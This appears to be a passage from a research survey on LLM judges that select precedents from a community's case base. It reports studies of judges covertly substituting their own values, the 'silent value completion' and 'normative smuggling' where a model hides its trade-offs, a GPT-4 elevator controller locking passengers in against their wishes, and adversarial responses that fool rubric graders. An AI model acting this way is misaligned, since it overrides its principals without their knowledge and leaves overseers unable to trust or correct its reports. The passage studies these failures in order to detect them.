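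The same is true of case C, in which the community agreed, with conditions, to help track a 16-year-old who was threatening to run away. If bullying is a less urgent danger than running away, that difference is a reason not to extend C to the new parent. If the community had refused despite the danger, the same difference would make C a stronger reason to refuse the new parent. A judge that isn't shown the verdict can identify the difference but can't determine whether it weakens or strengthens C as a precedent.

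DeepSeek's decisions fit this logic only in part. Its approval rate was highest (73.6%) when the precedents were weaker requests with "approve" verdicts, and lowest (5.6%) when they were stronger requests with "deny" verdicts. Both results make sense, because a new request should succeed if a weaker one did and fail if a stronger one did. But the denial of a weaker request is weak evidence about a request that lacks its flaws, and these denials still cut approvals from 59.2% to 28.7%. The model apparently followed the verdicts even when the facts justified setting them aside.

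A bare verdict may add little to a search for relevant cases. In *ReaKase-8B* (2025), Tang, Qiu and colleagues trained an embedding model to find the cases that Canadian court decisions cite. Adding the text of the judgment, usually a short sentence, didn't improve the results, so they left it out but kept a 100-word explanation by GPT-5 of how the facts and issues led to the judgment. *ECtHR-PCR* (2024) reports that, for the European Court of Human Rights, searching only the court's legal reasoning worked better than searching only the facts or the whole document. Both studies tested search, where the goal is to match texts, and neither asked a model to judge whether a case governs. Still, they suggest that a community should record its reasons. Those reasons nearly always reveal the verdict, so a system that hides the verdict from the judge has to hide the reasons too.

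### Comparing the facts first

A two-stage design could use the verdict without letting it influence the comparison. First, the judge sees only the facts of the new prompt and the stored case, lists the differences, and notes which outcome each one favors. The system then adds the verdict and works out which differences are distinctions.

The second stage doesn't need a language model. For the worked pair, the first stage would record that p2 appears only in the stored case and favors the plaintiff. Software can then look up who won and apply the factor model's definition of a distinction to keep or drop p2, so the language model never needs to know the winner. Splitting the work this way also fits the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose models were much better at the separate steps than at the whole comparison.

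The first stage has to be a separate call that never contains the verdict. Telling a model to disregard what it has read is a poor substitute. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found this with information about race and gender. Christian and Mazor gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and compared each model's answers with those it gave when the text didn't mention race or gender. The table shows the average distance between the two for GPT-4.1 in log-odds, where a distance of 1 multiplies or divides the odds of "yes" by about 2.7.

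| Instruction to GPT-4.1 | Distance from its blind answer |
|---|---|
| None | 3.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 |
| Answer from a redacted version later in the same conversation | 7.25 |
| Answer as if it didn't know | 9.24 |

Some of these instructions reduced the differences between groups, but all of them moved individual answers further from the blind ones. Both models are old, and a recorded verdict is a different kind of information from a person's race. Still, a blind call is so easy to make that there is little reason to rely on an instruction instead.

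Software should also do the redacting. When Christian and Mazor let the models consult a fresh copy of themselves, GPT-4.1 never mentioned race or gender, but its pronouns revealed the person's gender in 18% to 33% of the calls, depending on the instruction. The wording of a stored case can reveal its verdict just as easily, for example if it describes the request as "an obvious invasion of privacy".

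Even with the verdict perfectly redacted, a capable model can probably guess, for example, that a community declined to help someone secretly read a partner's messages, and it could select the case based on that guess. The model's own opinions can also enter in the first stage, where it identifies which outcome each fact favors. The design does prevent a judge from reading the verdict and then adjusting its account of the facts to fit.

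### Whether anyone has tested it

No published experiment seems to have compared this design with a judge that sees the verdicts from the start. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It used descriptions of credit card applications generated from ten factors, such as insufficient income or a long employment history. A model read each past application without its outcome and judged whether the new application's factors covered all of the past one's. For the cases it accepted, the model extracted the factors, and a fixed procedure used the recorded outcomes to decide the new application. The alternative was to give the model all the past cases in a single prompt and have it predict the result.

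With GPT-4o, the outcome depended on how many of the ten factors the new application had. Each cell gives two accuracies, one for when the procedure rejects applications by default and one for when it approves them by default.

| Factors in the new application | Facts first, then a fixed procedure | Better of two single prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24% / 46% | 64% / 60% |
| 8 | 74% / 66% | 52% / 62% |
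| 10 | 98% / 96% | 28% / 80% |

The impressive result in the last row is almost no evidence of how well the judge selects cases. An application with all ten factors covers every past case, so a judge that accepts everything makes no mistakes. An application with six factors covers a random past case only $2^{6-10}$, or about 6%, of the time. On those applications, the judge accepted far too many cases, and the system did worse than a coin toss.

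The comparison also can't isolate the effect of hiding the outcomes, because the two methods differed in the number of calls and in whether a program or the model did the final reasoning. The program had an advantage because the correct answers came from the same procedure it followed. The researchers assigned many of the past outcomes at random, so the models had little reason to prefer one outcome over another.

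A direct test would keep the model, the candidates and the instructions the same, and change only when the judge learns the verdict. It would also have to allow for cases where the verdict should change the selection, as in the worked pair. The cleanest test would use pairs of cases that match in every relevant fact, because the stored case then governs whichever way the community decided it. If a judge accepts such cases more often when the verdict is "declined" than when it is "helped", it is selecting by outcome.

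## When the judge's own values choose the cases

A judge that never sees the recorded verdicts can't pick cases by their outcomes, but its own values can still affect which facts it thinks matter. For example, a model that gives great weight to teenagers' privacy may treat the secret reading of messages as the core of the parent's request, choose case D (the partner's messages), and reject case C (the 16-year-old who threatens to run away). The parent then gets a refusal that reflects the model's values, although the selection looks like an ordinary comparison of texts.

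In value substitution, the judge selects or weighs cases by its own values instead of those the case base records, so its errors lean toward what it would have decided without any cases. Random errors push some decisions toward helping and others toward declining. A text bias, such as a preference for long entries, can also push decisions in one direction, but that direction depends on the texts, and the lean disappears when testers even them out. Suppose a model would refuse the parent without seeing any cases. If it still picks cases that lead to a refusal after testers have shuffled the list, evened out the lengths and reworded the request, value substitution becomes the likelier explanation.

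### The argument in four premises

There is a general argument that this will happen with any judge:

1. Calling two cases alike requires a standard for which features count.
2. Verdicts without reasons leave that standard open.
3. The judge must therefore settle it.
4. The judge settles it by dispositions it acquired in training.

If all four premises were true without exception, a case base could never guide an AI system independently of the judge's training. Each is at least partly true, but the second and third have important exceptions, and researchers do not yet have enough evidence for the fourth.

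### A standard for likeness

Sunstein (2001), in *Of Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning*, defends the first premise with a dispute about an airline. A state lets employers fire people for any reason, but its courts have made exceptions for refusing to commit a crime, claiming workers' compensation and helping the police investigate the employer. Employers can still fire someone for smoking on the premises, reporting a bank's possible regulatory violations to a credit bureau, or political activity outside work. An airline fires a copilot who refused to fly a plane the copilot believed was unsafe.

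One principle would forbid firing anyone for reasonably judging that an action is necessary to save lives. Another would allow firing anyone who disobeys a reasonable, job-related order that doesn't require a crime. Both are consistent with every precedent, but they give opposite answers for the copilot. Asking which precedent is closest doesn't help because, Sunstein argues, closeness depends on the principle. The legal scholar Edward Levi described courts as asking which earlier case is "more" similar, which Sunstein calls a serious mistake.

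Sunstein's later paper, *Analogical Reasoning* (2021), breaks an analogy into five steps. An earlier case has certain features, a new case shares some of them, and the law treated the earlier case in a certain way. Some principle explains that treatment, and the principle also covers the new case, so the law should treat the new case the same way. Finding the principle is the crucial and hardest step. An embedding search identifies only the shared features.

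Other legal philosophers reach a similar conclusion from different starting points. Caputo recounts H. L. A. Hart's example of a father who takes off his hat before entering a church to show his son how to behave. The boy can't tell from the act alone which features to copy. Ronald Dworkin also used the example of taking off hats, and said the meaning of the practice lies in the value it serves, courtesy. He also wrote that "analogy without theory is blind". Sunstein finds that too simple, because comparing cases can also help people discover which principles they hold.

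In *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, Schauer and Spellman (2017) argue instead that people first perceive a similarity, and that what they perceive depends on their knowledge, experience and training. An experienced lawyer may therefore see that two cases belong together without having formulated any principle.

If they are right, the first premise is false when "standard" means a rule that someone could write down. It could still be true if a trained sense of what matters also counts as a standard. But their account makes the fourth premise more plausible, because a language model's sense of similarity also comes from training, and most of that training had nothing to do with the community whose cases it is judging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* reports no consensus among philosophers on the rational basis for arguments from precedent,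 or even on whether such arguments have any rational force.

### How much the verdicts leave open

A small calculation shows how far verdicts alone can settle a standard. Suppose only three facts about a request can matter: whether it concerns a minor, whether someone is in danger, and whether the plan is secret. That makes eight kinds of request, and a rule specifies whether to help or decline for each, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules.

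If facts that a request doesn't mention count as absent and "helped with conditions" counts as "helped", the four invented cases belong to four different kinds, and each eliminates half of the remaining rules. That leaves 16 rules. The parent's request involves a minor, danger and secrecy, a combination that none of the four cases has, so eight of the 16 rules lead to helping the parent and eight to declining.

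The verdicts become more informative if the judge can assume which side each fact favors, as in the factor model. Suppose danger and the involvement of a minor can only favor helping, and secrecy can only favor declining. Only eight rules then fit the four cases, and six of them lead to helping the parent. The record therefore still allows both answers, and the count doesn't imply a 75% chance that the community would help, because the rules may not be equally likely.

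One more case could settle it. If the community had already helped a parent secretly read the messages of a minor who was in no danger, every remaining rule would also lead it to help this parent, whose child is in danger. Sunstein gives a legal example of the same kind of constraint. If an earlier decision protects an employee who reported an employer's apparent drug use to the authorities, no plausible principle would allow an employer to fire one who reported apparent tax fraud.

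The second premise is therefore true of only some prompts, and a community can leave fewer prompts open by choosing its cases well. Caputo describes a series of variants that differ only in a person's age. If the verdict changes when the person is an adult instead of a minor, a model can learn that age matters in requests of that kind.

But variants only test the facts that someone thought to vary. Caputo objects that in the Washington group's process, experts choose those facts, so the case base reflects their view of what could matter and may leave out groups that the experts don't represent. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 kinds of request, and a general AI assistant would encounter far more than ten relevant facts, so even a carefully built case base will leave many prompts open.

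### Abstaining or inferring the community's standard

When the record doesn't settle which facts matter, the judge could report that C matches the parent's request in one important way and D in another, and that no stored case shows which similarity matters more. A person could then decide, and the decision would become a new case.

Abstaining helps only if the system handles it sensibly. If the system falls back on the nearest case, as Chen and Zhang's does, the embedding model determines which case governs. If the system refuses by default, abstaining has the same effect on the parent as choosing D.

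The judge could also infer the community's standard from the rest of the case base. Sunstein thought in 2001 that computers couldn't reason by analogy because they couldn't make evaluative judgments. But he left open that they might one day determine whether a principle fits the commitments of most people in a community. A current model can at least attempt this by reading a few hundred verdicts, proposing several standards that might explain them, and checking how many verdicts each one fits.

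In Dworkin's theory of judging, as Caputo summarizes it, a judge first discards the interpretations that don't fit most of the important precedents, which is roughly what inferring a standard involves. The judge then chooses the remaining interpretation that shows the community's law in the best moral light. That choice depends partly on the community's political morality and partly on the judge's own sense of justice. Inferring a standard therefore reduces the influence of the judge's values, but can't remove it when two standards fit equally well.

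It also conflicts with hiding the verdicts. Suppose one community cares most about age and another about secrecy, and both have decided the same requests. A judge that sees only the facts gets identical input from both, so it can't choose different precedents for them. A system could avoid this by using a separate call to infer each community's standard from other decided cases. It would then give the judge that standard and the facts of each candidate case, without the verdict. Nobody seems to have tested this.

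So the third premise is too strong. The judge doesn't have to settle the standard itself, but it will if its instructions require an answer, don't let it abstain, and include no evidence about the community.

### What training contributes

The fourth premise is that a judge given no other standard relies on its training. Caputo discusses an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic trained a model on a single general principle, roughly that it should do what is good for humanity. The model was good at detecting harm, but the researchers warned that an AI system's interpretation of such a principle "will necessarily be culture-bound". Caputo adds that models tend to reproduce the most common views in their training data. A judge that relies on its training therefore poses the greatest risk to communities with unusual norms.

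*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a model filling a gap in its rules. GPT-4 controlled an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm. A passenger mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus, and then a couple got in and insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the elevator for their own safety. It later released them, reasoning that keeping them there would do more harm than good. The laws contain no instruction to weigh one harm against the other.

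In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) looked for such choices in safety-training data, in which people had compared pairs of responses and marked the better or safer one. The researchers had GPT-4o judge which response each of 21 principles favored. In 15% to 20% of the pairs, at least two principles favored different responses, so whoever chose between the responses had to give one principle priority.

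To describe these priorities, the researchers measured how often an annotator $a$ sides with principle $c$ when it conflicts with principle $c'$:

$$PS_{c > c'}(a) = \Pr(a \text{ sides with } c \mid c \text{ and } c' \text{ conflict})$$

They used these rates to rank the principles for each human and model annotator, then compared the rankings by counting the pairs of principles that two annotators put in opposite orders. They report that the rankings of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed significantly from those implied by the human choices. These models are old, but the finding is fairly direct evidence that a model can apply the same principles as people and weight them differently.

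People's choices didn't always match the principles either. When all the principles that weren't neutral supported the same response, people still chose the other one 28.9% of the time in one dataset and 14.4% in the other. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) suggests that such choices often come from misreading or ignoring the principles. A judge can also misread a case, so a wrong selection alone doesn't show that the judge's values differ from the community's.

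Several recent studies show that judges' errors are at least not independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found an even stronger pattern when it gave three language models 84 items on which the decision system Jev had made some of its most confident errors. The models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), compared with about 50% expected from their usual habits. The shared answer may have been defensible on items where human raters disagreed, but the models also repeated errors on items where the raters were unanimous.

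These errors have some common cause, and similar training is an obvious candidate. The models may share values, but they may instead share a misunderstanding, a weakness with long texts or a preference for certain wording. There is good evidence that judges have dispositions from training, but weaker evidence that those dispositions amount to a stable set of values, especially since small changes in how someone tells a story can change a model's moral verdict.

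### Silent value completion

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, November 2026) isolates what judges do when their instructions leave a conflict unresolved. It uses the term "silent value completion" for when a judge names a winner without stating the extra premise this requires. The term describes the model's output, not its reasoning or intentions.

In one of their examples, someone asks how to get to campus. Answer A offers walking or the bus and mentions the cost. Answer B recommends one option in a few words. A rubric with four criteria credits A for naming two options and mentioning cost, and B for choosing one option and being short. If A's criteria are weighted 0.35 each and B's 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. With the weights reversed, B wins by the same margin. The rubric doesn't specify the weights, so it doesn't determine a winner.

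The main test used simple tasks, such as comparing two numbers, with five yes-or-no criteria. The researchers told the judges which answer was better on each criterion so that the judges would not misread the answers. An answer could win only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer was better on at least one criterion, the judge had to reply that the comparison was undetermined. The instructions explicitly banned choosing the answer that won on more criteria.

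Six open models, run without step-by-step reasoning, judged every clear win and every tie correctly. But on the 1,345 conflicts, Mistral-Small-24B named a winner 9% of the time and GLM-4-9B 81%, with the other four in between.

Much of this was position bias. When the researchers swapped the two answers, only 577 of the 2,233 unsupported choices stayed with the same answer. In 766 conflicts, GLM-4-9B picked the same position both times and so chose opposite answers. It picked the same answer both times in only 176. The range of 9% to 81% measures how often these models failed to abstain, and they applied a stable preference far less often than that.

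All 577 stable choices went to the answer that won on more criteria, a method the instructions had banned. This is good evidence for the fourth premise, because the models brought a way of resolving conflicts that nobody had given them. But counting criteria is a habit of calculation rather than a moral value such as respect for privacy, and the study doesn't show that a judge would apply moral values as consistently.

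Reasoning nearly eliminated the problem when the rule was explicit. In a larger test that covered every combination of the five criteria, three open models with reasoning turned on broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments of conflicts. They also got every clear win and tie right, so they weren't abstaining every time.

The researchers then gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol the full text of the answers. It judged 200 conflicts in both orders, for a total of 400.

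| Instructions to GPT-6.1-sol | Named a winner | Named a winner without stating the trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rule for conflicts | 0 of 400 | 0 of 400 |
| Trade-offs left open | 176 of 400 | 119 of 400 |

Without the rule, the judge left its trade-off unstated in 29.8% of the conflicts. In all 176 of these cases, its own scores rated each answer better on something, so it had not overlooked the conflict. The output format also changed between the two conditions, so the rule may not explain the whole difference. On more realistic answers, GPT-6.1-sol was more open about its choices. It named a winner in 36 conflicts that it had reported, and stated its premise in 29 of them.

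An explicit rule also can't help if the judge rates the individual criteria differently from the people it works for. On pairs where four human raters all saw the same conflict between helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments. Each time, it correctly applied the rule to its own ratings, which showed no conflict.

Human ratings aren't interchangeable either. Pan and colleagues applied the same rule to each person's own ratings and then to the average of three other people's ratings. Across the same 2,707 comparisons, the result contradicted the person's overall choice 0.6% of the time with their own ratings and 28.8% of the time with the others'. Two communities could likewise agree that danger justifies reading a teenager's messages but disagree about whether bullying is dangerous enough.

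### Age against secrecy

The study compared answers, but choosing between stored cases can have the same structure. The parent's request concerns a 15-year-old and a secret plan. Case C involves a 16-year-old, so it matches on age, but it doesn't mention secrecy. Case D matches on secrecy but involves an adult.

Suppose only these two features count, age has weight $w$, and secrecy has weight $1 - w$. C then has a score of $w$ and D a score of $1 - w$, so C's lead is

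$$w - (1 - w) = 2w - 1$$

If the case base allows any weight on age from 0 to 1, C's lead can be anything from −1 to 1, and neither case has better support. Pan and colleagues accept a case as the winner only if it comes out ahead under every permitted weighting. If other verdicts showed that this community gives age a weight of at least 0.6, C's lead would be at least 0.2, and the judge could choose C without adding a value of its own.

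A judge that picks D without such evidence has treated secrecy as more important than age. Its output may only label D "relevant" and C "not relevant", which would hide this choice from readers. Asking for a reason would help, but the judge might give the reason that both requests involve reading messages secretly, which is true but doesn't explain why secrecy counts for more than age.

Unlike the judges in the study, a judge of precedents can accept both. But if C and D have one vote each and the nearest case breaks the tie, D will probably win because of the shared wording. The judge would have avoided a value judgment, but the outcome of the parent's request would then depend on a measure of textual similarity.

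### When the judge is right to resist

Value substitution could sometimes help, because a community's record can be wrong. Moderators make mistakes, crowds can be prejudiced, and a case base can preserve decisions that the community now regrets. A judge that faithfully selects bad precedents will extend their errors to new prompts. A judge that relies on its own values instead could protect people, particularly those who had little say in the original decisions.

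Legal theory gives this view some support. According to Caputo, Dworkin held that judges should usually respect the political morality of their community but give more weight to justice when the rights of a minority are at stake. Courts can also overrule precedents, as the US Supreme Court did in 2022 when it overturned the constitutional right to abortion. The majority called following precedent "a norm but not an inexorable command", and the dissenting justices accused the majority of abandoning that principle altogether.

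In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court allowed a state to sterilize people against their will. A later judge who followed the case would repeat a grave injustice, which is a good reason not to make precedents absolute. But the case also shows the danger of putting values above precedent, which Sunstein, as Caputo reports, blames for the decision. Justice Holmes preferred the outcome because of a broad principle of public welfare and used analogies to justify it afterward.

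A precedent is supposed to restrain judges who disagree with it. If the judge follows only the cases it agrees with, the case base has no influence on the prompts where the judge and the community differ. The judge's values may be better than the community's on some prompts and worse on others, but the judge can't be trusted to tell which, because it would use those same values to decide.

A court that overrules a precedent has to say so and give reasons, so others can criticize or reverse the decision. A relevance judge that rejects C because it disapproves of tracking teenagers may report only that C isn't relevant. The record then stays the same, and the community doesn't learn that the model disagreed. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, call it "normative smuggling" when a model's criteria replace the user's reasons while the result looks neutral. They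 also point out that a model applies its interpretation to everyone who uses it, whereas a human official's reading is usually easier to trace and appeal.

It is better for the judge to decide whether a case is relevant separately from whether it agrees with the verdict. The judge can then accept C as a precedent and make its disagreement visible by flagging the verdict as possibly wrong, much as Chen and Zhang suggest for human users. As a safeguard, the system can still refuse or wait for a person if following the verdict could cause serious harm before anyone reviews it.

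### Two tests for value substitution

Testers can look for value substitution by giving one judge the case bases of two communities that disagree. They keep the model, instructions and stored requests the same, and change only the verdicts and any recorded reasons. The judge must have some way to learn each community's standard, or it will have no reason to select different cases. If it follows the record, the cases it selects from each case base should lead to that community's decisions.

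Suppose communities X and Y reach opposite verdicts on 100 prompts. Without any cases, the model agrees with X on 70 of the prompts and with Y on 30. The table shows how often three kinds of judge would lead to the right decision.

| Judge | Accuracy for X | Accuracy for Y |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the cases | 100% | 100% |
| Follows the cases 80% of the time, otherwise its own values | 94% | 86% |
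| Always follows its own values | 70% | 30% |

The second judge would look good in a test with either community alone. A test with both would show a difference of eight points, but that understates the problem because the model's own verdicts are sometimes right for Y too.

A second test measures the lean directly by checking whether the judge's errors correlate with its own verdicts. Testers first ask the model to decide each prompt several times without cases, and keep the prompts on which it gives a steady answer. If $v_0$ is that answer and $v^*$ is the community's verdict, the lean is

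$$L = P(\text{error} \mid v_0 \neq v^*) - P(\text{error} \mid v_0 = v^*)$$

The second judge in the table is wrong on 20% of the prompts where its own verdict differs from the community's and on none of the others, so $L$ is 20 percentage points. If its errors were random, $L$ would be about zero. Counting how many errors match the model's own verdict isn't enough when there are only two possible verdicts, because every error on a prompt where the model disagrees with the community necessarily matches the model's verdict.

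Combining the two tests largely corrects the weakness of each. A judge with a strong text bias might select the same cases for both communities because the requests have the same wording, and so fail the first test without substituting its own values. In the second test, an effect of difficulty can look like an effect of values, because models may disagree with a community mostly about prompts that are hard for everyone. In the combined test, each prompt appears once with a community that agrees with the model and once with one that doesn't, so its wording and much of its difficulty are the same on both sides of the comparison.

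Testers should also compare the selected cases with the ones that members of each community would have chosen. They could then describe the difference using the measure that Buyl and colleagues developed for principles, for example by reporting how often the judge and the members each favor age over secrecy when the two conflict.

### The closest existing studies

No published study seems to have run either test on a model that selects precedents. Chen and Zhang came closest to the two-community test. They used two groups that rated the toxicity of the same posts differently, and each group had its own case base. With GPT-4 Turbo selecting the cases, the system was more accurate than written rules for both groups.

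The same model could therefore serve two groups with different standards, which is some evidence against it completely substituting its own values for theirs. But the vote of all the candidate cases did about as well without the model selecting any, so the groups' recorded ratings explain most of the result. Chen and Zhang don't report what happened when one group's cases replaced the other's, or whether the model chose different cases for the two groups.

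The experiment by Yao and colleagues includes half of the second test, because the models also decided each request without precedents. Recorded verdicts shifted even GPT-5.6 Luna's steady decisions, so precedents can still influence a model that has a prior verdict. But the researchers supplied those precedents, so the experiment can't show whether Luna would have chosen them.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared a judge's mistakes with its own answers, on questions with known correct answers. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. They also underrated more accurate models, because a judge can't reward a right answer to a question that it gets wrong. A relevance judge could treat precedents similarly, accepting those that support its own verdict and rejecting those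 that would correct it. But the study tested knowledge, and a model may defer more readily to a community about its norms than to another model about a fact.

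## Stating the criteria in advance and auditing the judge

One remedy for a judge's hidden trade-offs is to stop asking the model for an overall verdict. Instead, experts or community members decide beforehand which features matter and how to combine them. The model then answers one narrow question per feature, and ordinary software uses the answers to determine which stored cases to accept.

### Four questions about the worried parent

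Suppose a community has agreed on four questions for requests to monitor someone, perhaps starting from the details that swayed its experts when they built the case base:

- **Relation:** Is the person asking responsible for the other person's care?
- **Age:** Is the other person a teenager?
- **Danger:** Does the request describe a specific danger to that person?
- **Secrecy:** Would the monitoring happen without that person's knowledge?

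| Request | Relation | Age | Danger | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A, employee's messages | No | Not stated | No | Not stated |
| B, 8-year-old's tablet | Yes | No | No | Not stated |
| C, 16-year-old who may run away | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| D, partner's messages | No | No | No | Yes |

The community also needs a rule for combining the answers. It might accept a stored case that matches the new prompt on relation, danger and at least one of the other two criteria. Only C passes, so the parent gets conditional help. A stricter community might also require a match on secrecy. C would then fail, no precedent would remain, and a person would have to decide. Both rules are defensible, and under either one the community decides how much secrecy matters before anyone knows whom that decision will affect.

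The model can answer the questions about each stored case once, when the case is added, and people can check the answers. For 100 cases and four questions, that is 400 short answers. A new prompt then needs only four more. Since the model never compares two texts, the order of the candidates can't affect its answers, and shared wording has less influence.

Small errors still add up. If the model is 95% accurate on each question and its errors are independent, it gets all four right only 81% of the time. A mistake about the new prompt also affects the comparison with every stored case.

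### Good rankings with poor labels

Nobody seems to have tested this method on choosing precedents. Most of the evidence comes from general search.

Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, had Llama 3 8B, a small open model, grade passages from 0 to 3 on four criteria: how precisely the passage answers the query, how much of it concerns the query, whether it is about the same subject, and whether it gives useful background. They used a separate call for each criterion. In a fifth call, they gave the model the query, the passage and the four grades, and asked for an overall grade.

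In a 2024 competition with 25 queries, these labels produced almost the same ranking of search systems as human labels did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.95. But only 39% of the individual labels matched the human grade, and kappa was 0.3 for separating irrelevant passages from all others. If grades of 2 and 3 count as relevant, the published counts imply that the model accepted 87% of the relevant passages and 50% of the irrelevant ones, and that most of the passages it accepted were irrelevant.

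It isn't clear that splitting the judgment helped much. Tau was slightly higher when the researchers used only the grade for subject than when they used all four criteria. With Llama 3 8B, the method also took 5.4 times as long as UMBRELA, which asks for a single overall grade.

In the fifth call, the model decides the overall verdict and can set aside its earlier grades. Farzi and Dietz also tried adding up the four grades and converting the total with a fixed table, so that 10 to 12 points gave a 3 and 7 to 9 gave a 2. This version's tau in the competition was 0.93, so combining the grades in software worked nearly as well, at least for ranking systems.

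The benefit also depends on what the designers split up. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Xinran Zhang (2026) compared ways of checking an answer against a reference text. On two datasets where an answer had to be complete, splitting the answer into claims and checking each was less accurate than a single overall judgment. On one of those datasets, splitting the reference and checking whether the answer covered each part was 12.5 to 21.3 percentage points more accurate than the overall judgment, but used 28% to 29% more tokens.

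A likely reason is that a model checking only what an answer contains can miss what it leaves out. The same could happen with precedents if a model goes through the facts of a stored case one by one. Nothing in case D would lead it to check for danger, whereas a fixed list of questions would.

### Programs that grade without the model

In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (November 2026), Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues went further and removed the language model from the grading. For each search topic, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote three short Python programs, using the official definitions of the grades and a few examples from other topics. The programs graded every document, mostly by matching words and phrases.

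Each program answers four yes-or-no questions about a passage: whether it is on the subject, contains some answer, contains an exact answer, and is mainly about the query. A fixed formula converts the answers into a grade from 0 to 3, and the final label is the average of the three programs' grades, rounded down. For the query "when was the salvation army founded", one passage mentions only that the organization took its name in 1878. The programs gave it grades of 1, 0 and 1. The average is 0.67, so the label is 0, which matches the human grade.

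The table shows agreement with trained human assessors, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. In the last two columns, the program writer and the competing judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, also saw 16 human labels for each topic.

| Collection | Programs | Sonnet 5.5 | Programs, 16 labels | Sonnet 5.5, 16 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web passages, 2020 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Web passages, 2021 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
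| Web passages, 2022 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Robust04, long documents | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| TREC-COVID, long documents | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

On short web passages, the programs did about as well as a current language model, and better when both had human labels. On long documents, the programs did worse.

Writing the programs cost $0.17 to $0.49 per topic, either without topic labels or with 16 of them. With 16 labels, the programs became cheaper than Sonnet at around 200 to 350 documents, far more than the 15 candidates for a new prompt. A single program for all topics reached an alpha between −0.09 and 0.12, which is close to chance, so writing one program for all prompts to save money would probably not work well. For a case base, it therefore makes more sense to have a language model answer the questions and use a program only to combine the answers.

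The result with human labels is more directly useful. The 16 examples covered every grade, and the first four, one per grade, accounted for more than half of the improvement. Labeling the three passages that best matched the query's words hardly helped. The researchers think the written definitions don't specify where assessors draw the line between grades, and that examples from every grade show it. A community could store examples of each answer to each of its questions, such as one worry that counts as a specific danger and one that doesn't.

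### Testing the criteria themselves

A question can sound reasonable and still be easy for a bad answer to satisfy. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that rewards answers for being helpful, factual and clear. A model using it might give a high score to a fluent answer that invents a 60-day return period when the store's policy allows 30 days.

The Amazon researchers audited six sources of general rubrics in four ways. They checked whether each criterion was well formed, whether different models gave similar scores with it, whether the scores matched human preferences, and how easily a response could score high while violating the criterion's purpose. For the last test, one model wrote 500 attacks on each criterion, a second scored them, and a third checked whether the high-scoring ones violated the criterion's purpose. The fool rate is the share of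 attacks that succeeded.

No source was best on every measure. Agreement between models was a poor guide to how easy the criteria were to exploit. One set of rubrics had an alpha of 0.56 and a fool rate of 52%, while another had an alpha of 0.32 and a fool rate of 30%. The second set's criteria applied to 3% of prompts on the dataset where the researchers measured this, so its lower fool rate doesn't make it the better set.

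Roy and colleagues then revised their criteria by stating what not to reward, limiting the maximum score, and making the wording more concrete. This lowered the fool rate from 46.4% to 36.0% and barely changed agreement between models. The exact rates are uncertain because, in a validation sample, people confirmed only about 73% of the violations that the checking model reported. The study tested the quality of responses and did not involve precedents.

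The method would still be useful for a case base, because users can learn what to write to get the answer they want. If any expression of concern satisfies the question about danger, someone who wants to spy on a teenager only has to add "I'm worried about her". A repaired question could require a specific event or threat and state that worry alone doesn't count, but a user could still invent a threat.

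### Whether models can detect the features

Before asking a model about fixed features, it helps to know whether the model detects them. In October 2026, *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* tested this for the 26 factors on the CATO list for trade secret disputes. The researchers fed short passages to three open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, recorded the models' activations, and trained a simple classifier to predict from them whether each factor was present.

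The classifiers were almost perfect for every factor in every model, with an AUC of at least 0.998, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means every passage with the factor scores higher than every passage without it. But a classifier that only counted words and word pairs was also almost perfect, so the activations may reflect little more than typical vocabulary. Language models wrote most of the passages, each two to four sentences long and built around one factor. Real requests mix several features and describe them less directly.

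The researchers also looked for single internal features that could predict a factor. In the smallest model, the same feature was the best predictor both that information could be reverse engineered and that the defendant had actually reverse engineered it. The classifiers that used all the activations didn't have this difficulty, but the overlap suggests where to look for mistakes. A threat to run away and an actual attempt might be a similar pair in a case base.

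The study offers mild encouragement for asking a model about specific features, since even small models hold information that could support an answer. It doesn't show that they use this information when they reply, because the researchers didn't change the activations to see whether the output changed. A community therefore has to test the replies directly. The best test texts would be near-identical pairs, such as "she has threatened to run away" and "she has never threatened to run away".

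### What a fixed list leaves out

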